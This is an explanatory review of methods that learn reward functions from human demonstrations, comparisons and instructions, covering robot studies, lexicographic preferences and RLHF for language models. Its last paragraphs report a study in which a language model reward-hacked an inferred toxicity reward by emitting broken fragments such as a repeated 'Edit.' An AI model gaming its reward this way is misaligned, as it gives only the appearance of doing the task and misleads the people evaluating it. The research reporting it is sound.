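Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined demonstrations and comparisons in an algorithm called DemPref. People find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, so their demonstrations are often poor. Comparisons are easier to give accurately, but each one carries little information. DemPref therefore uses a few demonstrations to find roughly the right rewards, then comparisons to refine the estimate. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended the method and changed how it selects questions.

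Both papers assume that the return of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of known features, $\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. The robot has to learn the weights ω, whose overall length is at most 1. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible set of weights, and starts by setting the belief from the demonstrations $\xi^D$:

$$b^0(\omega)\propto P(\omega)\exp\Big(\beta^D\,\omega\cdot\sum_{\xi^D}\Phi(\xi^D)\Big)$$

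Here $P(\omega)$ is a flat prior and $\beta^D$ is the assumed reliability of the demonstrations. Since $\beta^D$ is finite, DemPref infers the reward jointly from demonstrations and comparisons rather than using comparisons only to break ties.

The formula uses only the demonstration's own return and omits the part of the Boltzmann model that compares it with the returns of the alternatives. In the parcel example, the person took route A, which has a return of $-(1+3w)$. The shortened formula makes $w=0$ the most probable value, because A's return is highest there. But a person with $w=0$ cares only about exposure and would have preferred C. The full model with β = 1 gives route A a probability of 27 per cent at $w=0$, 62 per cent at $w=0.4$ and 12 per cent at $w=1$, so it correctly favours a value in the middle.

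Computing the omitted term requires summing over every trajectory the person could have produced, which is rarely practical for a robot arm. A small $\beta^D$ limits the error from leaving the term out. Bıyık and colleagues mostly use 0.02. At that value, the shortened formula makes $w=0$ only about 6 per cent more probable than $w=1$ in the parcel example.

Palan and colleagues then choose each question using volume removal, a rule that favors pairs of trajectories the robot's model predicts the person is equally likely to choose. Bıyık and colleagues show that two copies of the same trajectory get the best possible score under this rule, because the robot can't predict which copy the person will choose, even though the answer provides no information.

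Their alternative is to choose the question $Q$ with the largest expected information gain:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_{Q}\Big[H(q\mid Q,b)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim b}\,H(q\mid \omega,Q)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $q$ is the person's answer. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's weights, because people sometimes choose the worse of two similar options. For two identical recordings, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero.

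The parcel robot's comparison of D and E shows a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a simulator can also show versions ten times as long, with the person choosing between 30 minutes with an exposure of 30 and 60 minutes with an exposure of 10. The person's preference should switch at $w=0.4$ in both comparisons. If $w$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/6 and 0.6, and β is 1, the two questions compare as follows.

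| Question | Chance that the person names the faster route | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes | 48% | 0.06 bits |
| Routes ten times as long | 46% | 0.78 bits |

Volume removal scores the short routes slightly higher, because 48 per cent is closer to an even split. Information gain scores the long routes much higher, because their costs usually differ enough for the person to answer reliably.

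After the answer $q_i$ to question $Q_i$, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the next question:

$$b^{i+1}(\omega)\propto P(q_i\mid Q_i,\omega)\,b^{i}(\omega)$$

The method stops asking questions when no question would give enough information to justify the effort of answering it. The designer has to measure that effort on the same scale as bits of information, and can base it on how long a question takes or how hard the options are to interpret.

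Choosing questions by information gain can lead to different questions than choosing them by regret. If every value of $w$ that is still plausible makes D the better route, a robot that only has to choose between D and E doesn't need to ask anything else. But a robot that maximises information gain will keep narrowing $w$ until the questions become too burdensome. The extra precision is useful only if the robot later faces choices that depend on it.

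Bıyık and colleagues also argue that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. Bayes' rule produces the same belief from a given set of demonstrations and answers in any order, but the robot can design better questions if it has already seen the demonstrations. This follows directly for a single question. For a series, the claim depends more on the simulations, because the robot picks only the best next question each time, which may not lead to the best series.

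### What the robot experiments found

Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated users on three tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with the arm of a Fetch robot. They gave the algorithm zero, one or three demonstrations, followed by 25 comparisons, and ran each condition eight times. They measured the average cosine similarity between the inferred and true reward weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

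| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching | 10 | 20 |

Each row gives the number of questions needed to reach the same score. The stated set-up had only 25 questions, so it is unclear how the researchers obtained the figures of 30 and 35. Still, a single demonstration reduced the number of questions needed on all three tasks.

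More demonstrations didn't always help. On the reaching task, three gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations making the robot more confident in the wrong weights. The formula for the robot's belief makes this likely because it treats every demonstration as independent evidence, so it counts a flaw shared by all three demonstrations three times.

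Palan and colleagues also tried including the demonstration in the questions. The simulated user ranked it against two new trajectories, and the highest-ranked of the three carried over to the next question. This guarantees that each question includes at least one reasonable option. The change helped most when the first demonstration was poor. On the landing task with a good demonstration, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

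Fifteen people used two systems to train a real Fetch robot to move its hand close to a goal while keeping the hand low and away from an obstacle. With one system, they gave five demonstrations, from which the robot learned by Bayesian IRL. With the other, DemPref with volume removal, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The robot then performed the task in a changed layout.

Participants said that the DemPref robot did the task better and that they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). Many had trouble steering the arm, and several complained about the comparisons, which each took about 45 seconds to generate.

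The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and the obstacle stood closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have helped. The 2026 work on machine teaching similarly found that feedback from one environment may not determine the weights needed in another. The shortened formula could have contributed to the failure if the baseline also used it, since it can reward a feature just because the demonstrations contain a lot of it.

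People in the study preferred giving one demonstration and 15 comparisons to giving five demonstrations. Nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show whether the demonstration was needed. The researchers chose the amounts of data so that both systems would work about equally well with a simulated user, but one may have taken people more time or effort than the other. Bıyık and colleagues report the same simulations and study again, so their paper isn't independent confirmation.

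Bıyık and colleagues ran new simulations to test the order of the data, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions for each of four tasks. The robot either saw a demonstration and then chose 15 questions, chose its questions first and took the demonstration into account only afterwards, or had questions alone. Estimates were clearly worse without the demonstration, especially after only a few questions. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better than putting it last, but only slightly. The demonstration was the trajectory with the highest true reward among all those in 500,000 randomly generated questions, so it was free of the errors that made people's demonstrations a problem in the robot study.

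The researchers also compared the two rules for choosing questions. In simulation, information gain learned faster on every task and led to fewer wrong answers. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and about a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the Fetch arm. Each received 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). For driving and tossing, participants also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. This is good evidence for information gain, but these experiments didn't test the value of adding demonstrations.

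### When the demonstrations break the tie

One method reverses the roles of the two kinds of data. Arenz and Neumann, in *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, start from maximum-entropy IRL, which chooses the weights θ that make the demonstrations most probable. They then add the person's answers as constraints:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \log P(D\mid\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\cdot\big(\phi_{i,1}-\phi_{i,2}\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for every comparison } i$$

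Here $\phi_{i,1}$ and $\phi_{i,2}$ list the features of the preferred and rejected options. The method also accepts star ratings and, for some trajectories, exact reward values. An option with more stars must earn at least as much reward as one with fewer.

This method reverses strict tiebreaking by using the demonstrations to choose among the rewards that agree with the comparisons. For the person who walked route A but later preferred G to F, a strict tiebreaker could not set $w$ above 0.6. Arenz and Neumann's method must keep $w$ at 0.8 or above to agree with that answer, and within that range 0.8 makes the demonstration most probable. The method does not allow for mistaken answers. If two answers contradict each other, the only reward that satisfies both may be one that rates the options as equal.

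In experiments that Arenz and Neumann describe as preliminary, a simulated agent moved on an 8 by 8 grid where each tile had a random reward between 0 and 100. The algorithm received two demonstrations, then 100 new comparisons in each round. The researchers measured how well the learned reward predicted the actions of an agent with the true reward. Each type of feedback (comparisons, star ratings and exact values) improved substantially on the demonstrations alone and came close to recovering the true reward.

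However, the amount of data was very large, and only about 60 of the 10,000 comparisons in the last round affected the result, because the learned weights would have satisfied the others anyway. The algorithm had compared trajectories produced by random movement, and Arenz and Neumann concluded that such data carry little information. Their result strongly supports choosing questions carefully, as DemPref does.

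### Demonstrations for exploring Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replaced the short list of features with a neural network that learns from comparisons of short clips to predict reward from the game screen. The demonstrations mainly train the game-playing agent, which starts by imitating them and keeps them in memory while it learns to earn the predicted reward. In one version, the software also creates comparisons automatically by marking clips from the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's own games.

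The researchers tested imitation alone, comparisons alone and both together on nine games. In most experiments, a program answered the comparisons using the real game score, which the player never saw. The combination beat imitation alone in seven games and exceeded human performance in two. Demonstrations helped most in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player that moves at random almost never scores. Without them, the player reached few situations worth comparing.

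Using both kinds of data may have improved results in these games because the demonstrations led the player to parts of the game it wouldn't have found by itself, so the improvement doesn't prove that they made the reward less ambiguous. Palan and colleagues point out that this approach learns one collective reward and needs far more data than people can provide by steering a physical robot. DemPref uses a much simpler reward so that it can learn one person's wishes in about half an hour of that person's time.

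The experiments that combine the two kinds of data differ in which conditions they compare.

| Experiment | Source of the answers | Demonstrations alone | Comparisons alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues, simulations | Simulated users | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palan and colleagues, robot study | 15 people | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bıyık and colleagues, order of data | Simulated users | No | Yes | Yes |
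| Arenz and Neumann | Simulated users | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Mostly the game score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To show whether demonstrations and comparisons each add something to the other, a study must test demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, and both together on the same task. The DemPref papers compare the combination with each kind of data alone, but in separate experiments. In simulation, adding a demonstration gave better results than comparisons alone, and with real people, replacing most of the demonstrations with comparisons gave better results than demonstrations alone. The simulated users followed the model of human choice that the algorithm assumed, so their results probably overstate how much a clumsy demonstration from a real person would add.

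### Asking about the reward itself

A person can also choose among reward functions directly. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann and colleagues show a designer several candidate reward functions and ask which would work best in the training environment. The algorithm treats the choice as evidence about the true reward, without assuming any of the candidates is correct. It selects the candidates to make the choice as informative as possible. In new environments, this approach did substantially better than the original inverse reward design, which learns from a single reward written by the designer.

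What the algorithm learns depends on the behaviour each candidate produces. In the parcel example, rewards with $w=0.3$ and $w=0.5$ both send the robot along route A in the old building, so a designer who judges them by their results there has no reason to prefer either. The reward with $w=0.1$ leads to route C and the one with $w=0.8$ leads to route B, so choosing between them provides the same kind of information as comparing the two routes.

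*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with a spoken or written instruction. A large language model uses the instruction to identify which parts of the situation matter, and training then discourages the learned reward from depending on the rest. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to interpret it.

An instruction can determine parts of a reward function that some comparisons can't. All five parcel routes include one lift ride, so no ranking of them can reveal the penalty $v$ for using the lift. If the person says that only time and crowding matter, the robot can set $v$ to zero without showing them a route that avoids the lift. But the person hasn't said how many minutes are worth one close encounter, so the robot still needs demonstrations or comparisons to estimate $w$.

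## What follows if preference is defined as what breaks ties?

The parcel robot must find out what reward the person has, because it serves whatever that reward turns out to be. Tripathi and colleagues at the University of Colorado start instead from a task reward that the designer already knows, and try to decide which of a person's departures from it a robot should adopt. In their undated poster, they observe that decades of research on preference learning have produced no rigorous definition that separates a preference from the task itself. Under their own definition, if the task reward makes one option better than the rest, choosing it is just doing the task, and choosing another is an error. A preference can therefore only decide between tied options, including near-ties that the person treats as equal, such as receiving a million dollars or a million and one.

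Tripathi's thesis credits the definition to Xinyu Cao and Bradley Hayes, in the paper *"Preference in IRL" - What Does It Mean?* The thesis gives no year or place of publication for it. The paper does not appear to be publicly available, so readers have to judge the definition from the poster and the thesis.

### A detour for quiet coffee

In the thesis's main example, someone buys coffee on the way to work. Shops A and B sell the same things at the same prices and are on routes of equal length, but shop A plays loud music in the morning. The person goes to B because they want a calm start to the day. A task reward that counts only coffee and distance gives both shops the same score, so the choice is a matter of taste.

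Suppose the route past B is longer by δ. If the person still goes to B, Tripathi says they perceive the two options as equivalent. But if the detour is very long, going to B may no longer be reasonable, and the thesis looks for the δ at which this happens. The poster distinguishes three cases, which fit the coffee example as follows.

| Human reward | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The person agrees with the task reward | The person ignores the music and takes the shorter route |
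| Admissible | The person disagrees with the task reward, but their behaviour meets the task's basic requirements | The person goes to B, which adds two minutes |
| Inadmissible | The person's behaviour doesn't meet the basic requirements | The person goes to B, which adds an hour, and misses a meeting |

A robot can adapt to the person in the first two cases but not in the third.

Someone who accepts a detour probably doesn't have to see the two routes as equal. They may know that shop B is five minutes farther and think that a quiet shop is worth five minutes. The two explanations lead to different predictions if shop A turns its music down until it is only slightly louder than B. A person who disregards differences of up to five minutes would still go to B, because only noise would decide between the shops, while a person who trades minutes for quiet would switch to A. Watching someone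 go to B every morning doesn't show which explanation is right, and a robot that guesses wrong could make long detours for tiny improvements.

### Turning the definition into a test

To find a limit for δ, Tripathi uses the fact that even the best policy has good and bad days in an unpredictable environment. The method has five steps:

1. Learn the best policy $\pi^*$ for the task reward $R$.
2. Infer the person's reward $\hat R$ from demonstrations, using maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network that turns the features of a state into a reward.
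3. Compute the best policy for $\hat R$.
4. Run both policies many times and compare their returns. The comparison makes sense only if the task reward scores both.
5. Find the cut-off $c$, the highest return that at least 95 per cent of the runs of $\pi^*$ reach.

The accepted range extends from the cut-off $c$ to the return of the best run. The robot may adopt the person's policy if all its returns fall inside this range, and rejects it if none do. If only some do, the robot learns only from the runs that reached the cut-off.

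The thesis assumes that the person knows the environment completely, so it attributes any difference between $R$ and $\hat R$ to preference, even if the person misjudged a distance or pressed the wrong key. Up to 5 per cent of the best policy's own runs fall below the cut-off, even though Tripathi describes it as that policy's worst-case performance. The test can therefore reject one run in twenty by a person who does the task perfectly.

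### The grid and the highway

Tripathi first tried the method on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 3 for hitting a bomb, and either one ends the game. It can earn another point between walls on the way. The first row is lava, where it loses a point per cell, and every step has a small penalty. The agent's moves have uncertain results.

The second test used highway-env, a driving simulator, with three lanes and one user-controlled car. Other cars behave randomly, and Tripathi added noise to the vehicles' speed and steering because the simulator models their motion deterministically. The task reward favours a suitable speed, a safe distance and few lane changes, and gives 10 points for completing 30 time steps without a collision. A person drove the car by keyboard to produce the demonstrations. The IRL step estimated weights for nine features, six of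 which measure the distance to neighbouring cars.

| Environment | Type of user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Reaches the goal but misses the extra point | Accepted |
| Grid | Hits the bomb | Rejected |
| Grid | Takes a longer path, and sometimes gets both rewards | Partly accepted |
| Highway | Speeds, follows closely, overtakes often and crashes | Rejected |
| Highway | Sometimes speeds or follows too closely, but doesn't crash | Partly accepted |

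For the third grid user, a map of the cells visited after screening shows that the new policy avoids the path around the bomb. For the driver who doesn't crash, Tripathi reports that the policy learned from the accepted runs shows no risky behaviour. She presents these results as figures and case descriptions, without acceptance rates or average returns. The demonstrations were constructed to represent particular types of user, and the thesis includes no user study.

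None of the five cases directly tests the definition. The thesis describes the first grid user as "only able to" reach the goal, which sounds more like a lack of skill than a preference for leaving a point behind. A direct test would need two options with equal task reward and a person who prefers one of them. The experiments do show that a limit on returns can separate users who do well at the task from users who do badly.

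### How much detour is too much?

The cut-off depends on how unpredictable the environment is, with odd consequences. In the earlier example, the designer forgot the rug, but someone who knows about it could demonstrate the detour. Without discounting, the detour earns 4 points under the designer's reward and the route across the rug earns 6, but the robot loses a point and has to repeat the move each time its wheels slip.

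| Chance that a move slips | Cut-off | Share of detour runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 53% |
| 3 in 10 | 1 | 73% |

With perfect wheels, every run across the rug earns exactly 6, so the accepted range shrinks to a single value and the test rejects any behaviour that earns even a fraction of a point less. Worse wheels widen the range, although neither the person nor the rug has changed. The amount of noise Tripathi added in the highway experiment must likewise have affected how much deviation the test allowed.

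The table also shows a problem with keeping only the good runs. When one move in ten slips, the accepted detours are exactly those where the wheels never slipped. The person made the same choices on the rejected runs but was unlucky. A robot that learns from the accepted runs will always take the detour, as it would have without screening. Removing bad runs changes what the robot learns only when different choices caused the different returns, as they apparently did on the path around the bomb.

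Tripathi considers the limit very strict and hopes to relax it. She also notes that it applies only to complete trajectories, because it depends on total return, and suggests separate limits for individual features. These might help with a third problem, that a low return isn't the same as danger. A nervous driver who drives very slowly in the slow lane loses the reward for a suitable speed and could fall below the cut-off without endangering anyone. But a driver who follows too closely will often get through 30 time steps without a crash, and if those runs reach the cut-off, the robot learns from tailgating.

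### Who is right, the person or the task reward?

The method needs the task reward, which is usually what IRL is meant to find. In the rug example, the person's detour is evidence that the designer forgot something. But if the robot has perfect wheels, the test classifies the detour as an unreasonable preference, and the robot drives across the rug.

When applied to average returns, the test measures how much the person's behaviour loses under a given reward, which is the same quantity as the non-compatibility of Lazzati and colleagues. They conclude from a large loss that the reward explains the person poorly, while under the Colorado method a large loss means that the person's behaviour is unacceptable. The correct conclusion depends on whether the designer or the person knows more about what matters, which can't be determined from the returns alone.

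The test also doesn't reduce the ambiguity of the inferred reward. Someone who goes to shop B every day may want quiet or may be avoiding a colleague who goes to shop A. A reward for quiet and a reward for avoiding the colleague produce the same returns, so either both pass the test or both fail it.

Using a single human reward creates a further difficulty. According to the poster, that reward must rate the person's seemingly suboptimal choices as equal to the optimal ones. In the thesis, it also represents their preference. But if it rates shops A and B as equal, a robot that maximises it has no reason to choose B over A, and if it rates B higher, there is no tie. Two reward functions and a rule for combining them are needed to represent both a tie and what breaks it.

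### Ranking objectives and allowing some slack

Lexicographic decision making provides such a rule. It ranks objectives and considers a lower one only when options tie on all those above it, just as a dictionary compares second letters only between words with the same first letter. If travel time ranks above noise, a strict ranking would favor a route that saves one second, however much noise it adds. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) therefore adds slack, an amount of the first objective that the agent may give up to improve the second.

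Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the expected return, by the first objective, of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The second objective may choose only among the actions

$$A_2(s)=\Big\{a:\ \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\eta\Big\},\qquad \eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

where δ is the total loss that the designer will accept. In the worst case, the agent gives up η at every step, and the discounted sum $\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots$ equals $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is δ.

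This guarantee makes the rule strict. With γ = 0.9 and a total allowance of five minutes, the agent may give up only half a minute at each junction, so it can't take a five-minute detour to the quiet shop, even if it follows the fastest route for the rest of the journey. Wray and colleagues note that designers can relax the bound in practice.

Their method also lets the ranking depend on the state. They tested it with road data from ten American cities and a car that can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can take over. When the driver is tired, reducing fatigue comes first. On a map of central Boston, the policy sent the alert driver along a direct route and the tired driver along a longer one that the car could drive itself.

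Wray and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of time and fatigue can't always replace tie-breaking. Their example has two pairs of states, and the ranking of the objectives differs within each pair. The required behaviour is optimal in one pair only if the first objective has a weight of exactly one third, and in the other only if that weight is exactly two thirds, so no single weight produces the required behaviour in all four states.

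In the Colorado method, the randomness of the environment determines the size of the allowance, whereas with slack the designer chooses it, which at least makes the judgement visible. If the designer of the coffee robot allows a total loss of 2 points and the robot compares whole routes, the detour is admissible however well the wheels grip, but the robot then needs a second objective that favours the detour. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein study how agents whose models omit parts of the real world can learn such an objective from feedback. They use several forms of feedback to learn a penalty for harmful side effects, and combine it with the assigned task through a lexicographic ranking with slack. They report that this reduced side effects in three test domains.

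### Putting safety first

The Colorado definition ranks the task above the person's preference, which protects people only if the task reward includes the relevant dangers. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) instead ranks a safety cost first and ordinary reward second. The agent learns to be as safe as possible, then to earn as much reward as it can without giving up that safety. Unlike with ordinary constraints on cost, the designer doesn't have to know beforehand what level of safety is achievable. However, the algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning.

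Some of these algorithms use a tolerance τ when comparing actions. With enough learning, the loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same bound as in Wray and colleagues' work. The proof that the learned policy is optimal requires τ to be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a tolerance this small amounts to a strict ranking. A strict ranking would rule out the two-minute detour for quiet coffee.

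When the first objective is hard to learn, an agent may improve only on the second. Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on an intersection with dense traffic, in the same highway-env package that Tripathi used. The agent lost 1 point for each collision and earned 10 for reaching the destination. All the algorithms, including those from earlier work, had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" because they turn to the second objective when the first is too difficult. A real car that failed this way would get better at reaching its destination but would be no less likely to crash on the way.

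Ranking safety strictly first also conflicts with the assumption behind the lottery questions that some gamble between hot coffee and a spill is exactly as good as lukewarm coffee. Someone who puts avoiding spills strictly first would refuse every such gamble, however small the risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences in an MDP can't be represented by one reward function and need two in a fixed order. Standard IRL infers a single reward function, so it can't correctly represent such preferences.

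### Near-ties don't add up

Suppose a third coffee shop opens, and the person disregards differences of up to four minutes.

| Shop | Journey | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | Loud |
| B | 23 minutes | Moderate |
| C | 26 minutes | Quiet |

The person prefers B to A because a three-minute difference doesn't count and B is quieter. They prefer C to B for the same reason. But they prefer A to C because C takes six minutes longer, which does count. No single reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, construct a similar cycle to show that two ordered rewards can describe choices that one reward cannot.

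A robot can avoid cyclic preferences by measuring every option against the fastest one. Only shops A and B are then within four minutes of the best time, and the robot picks B because it is quieter. But if A closes, B becomes the fastest, C comes within the limit, and the robot switches to C. Its choice has changed because a shop it never visited closed. The slack rule and the Colorado cut-off both measure options against the best one, so both can produce such reversals.

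Hüyük and colleagues accept the cycles as part of how people choose and try to learn the threshold from comparisons. Their model gives the probability that option $x$ is noticeably better than option $y$ on objective $i$ as

$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i)\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with an added threshold $\varepsilon_i$, and $\alpha_i$ plays the role of β. If neither option is noticeably better on the first objective, the second objective determines the preference. The algorithm estimates both rewards, their order and the thresholds from the same comparisons, so people's choices determine how close two options must be to count as nearly tied.

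One test of the method used a simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first goal was for the patient's average white blood cell count to reach 5. Treatments that met this goal tied, and the experts then preferred the one that left the smaller tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, the method correctly predicted 92.4 per cent of new ones, compared with 89.1 per cent for a method that learns a single reward. The experts also preferred its treatments to the simulated clinicians' own in 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for the single-reward method. However, the comparisons were generated by the same two-reward model that the method assumes. The advantage was smaller when a single reward generated them.

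A second study used real records of liver transplants in the United States, with 4,070 patients and about 2.5 million observations in which one patient-organ pairing took priority over another. Hüyük and colleagues described each pairing by the patient's need (how soon they would die without a transplant) and the benefit (how much longer they would live with one). The single-reward method gave a fixed exchange rate between the two, so a large enough benefit could always outweigh a difference in need. In the two-reward model, need came first, and no benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than about 65 days. For differences below 60 days, the exchange rate in this model was also almost constant.

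This matches American practice, in which the system offers organs to the sickest patients first and clinicians may decline an offer in the hope of a better match. The 65 days therefore reflect what the allocation system did, and the doctors working within it might have chosen a different threshold.

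## Do language models learn from demonstrations and comparisons in this way?

Developers train most chatbots on both demonstrations and comparisons, but the usual procedure reverses the roles the two have in strict tiebreaking. Developers learn the reward function from the comparisons, and the demonstrations break ties between answers with equal reward.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It fits the definition of a policy if the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, describe the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages:

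1. The model learns to imitate written examples. This is behaviour cloning, and the result is called the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

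Developers now also use rewards from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, note that such rewards reduce reliance on subjective feedback but don't reveal what objective a model has learned.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the third stage looks for the policy that solves

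$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as they move apart. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not a person's reliability. The exact solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

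Suppose someone asks how to get coffee out of a rug, and the only possible answers are cold water and vinegar. The reference model recommends water 80 per cent of the time.

| Reward of vinegar minus reward of water | β | Probability of recommending vinegar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

In the first row the answers have equal reward, so the model keeps the proportions it learned from the written examples. In the other rows the comparisons favour vinegar, and they outweigh the examples once the difference in reward exceeds β log 4, or about 1.4β. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the answers with the highest reward and chooses among ties in the reference model's proportions.

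The tie here is between two answers under one reward function, as in the Colorado definition, not between two reward functions. The first condition of strict tiebreaking is that the learned reward must explain the written examples, and the procedure does not require this.

Checkable tasks produce many such ties. If every correct proof earns 1 point and every other attempt earns 0, a clear proof earns the same reward as an obscure one. With the penalty, the balance between clear and obscure proofs depends on how often the reference model writes each. If the penalty is removed, both kinds score equally under the objective, and the outcome depends on the starting model and the optimiser.

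### Learning one reward from both kinds of data

Li and colleagues show that the standard procedure in effect adds two rewards, one from the comparisons and one implicit in the reference model. The implicit reward equals β times the logarithm of the reference model's probabilities, much like the reward discussed earlier that only records observed behaviour. They argue that simply adding the two rewards doesn't account for how much data supports each, and illustrate this with two answers that are actually equally good.

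| Written examples (first answer, second answer) | Comparisons won (first answer, second answer) | Probability of the first answer, standard procedure | Probability of the first answer, joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 6, 4 | 60% | 51% |
| 6, 4 | 50, 50 | 60% | 51% |

In the second row the comparisons are tied, so the standard procedure copies the proportions from only ten written examples. It would do the same if nobody had made any comparisons and the reward model happened to rate both answers equally. Joint learning treats the hundred evenly split comparisons as strong evidence that the answers are equally good. They are equally good in this example, so neither method loses any return. The difference would matter if a chance imbalance in a small dataset favoured a worse answer.

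The joint method alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and improving the reward with both kinds of data. Each update on the demonstrations raises the reward of a written example and lowers the reward of text from the current model. These two changes cancel out once the model writes like the examples. Each update on the comparisons widens the gap in reward between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

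In a test on a one-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations and scored the results with a separate reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, joint learning scored 1.17 on average and RLHF scored 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so joint learning helped more when there were fewer comparisons. However, the demonstrations were model-written answers that people had preferred in an existing comparison dataset, so they already contained information from comparisons. The test is therefore weak evidence about demonstrations that people write themselves.

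They also trained a model with seven billion parameters, which averaged 64.8 per cent on six standard benchmarks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model, averaged 63.2 per cent. On a benchmark for reward models, joint learning raised the average from 71.2 to 72.6 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning questions, where the score rose from 69 to 77 per cent, while both chat scores fell by about a point. Demonstrations therefore seem to add useful information, but these tests don't show whether the demonstrations narrowed the set of plausible rewards or just supplied more good text.

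Sun and van der Schaar's survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), covers the wider effort to apply IRL to post-training, the training a model gets after it first learns from large amounts of text.

### Inferring what a trained model rewards

Researchers can also apply IRL to an already trained language model to infer which reward would explain its behaviour. Bou and colleagues do this in *The Alignment Auditor* using Bayesian IRL, which gives a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate.

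The researchers first trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so that they could check the inferred reward against it. For each prompt, they then collected one continuation from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's as the preferred one. They call these pairs demonstrations, but the pairs work like comparisons, and no person takes part. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of the text. The distribution over the weights starts as a bell curve centred on zero and changes over five rounds of data.

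The final reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for a model with eight billion. In a second test, on helpfulness instead of toxicity, the figure was about 73 per cent for both sizes.

The distribution helped identify inputs on which the inferred reward was unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, then used the spread of the possible rewards to detect the altered cases. This method scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection from the average reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier was close to chance.

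They then used the inferred reward to train the original model. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments, such as a repeated "Edit." With rewards from the second round onwards, the text was fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward.

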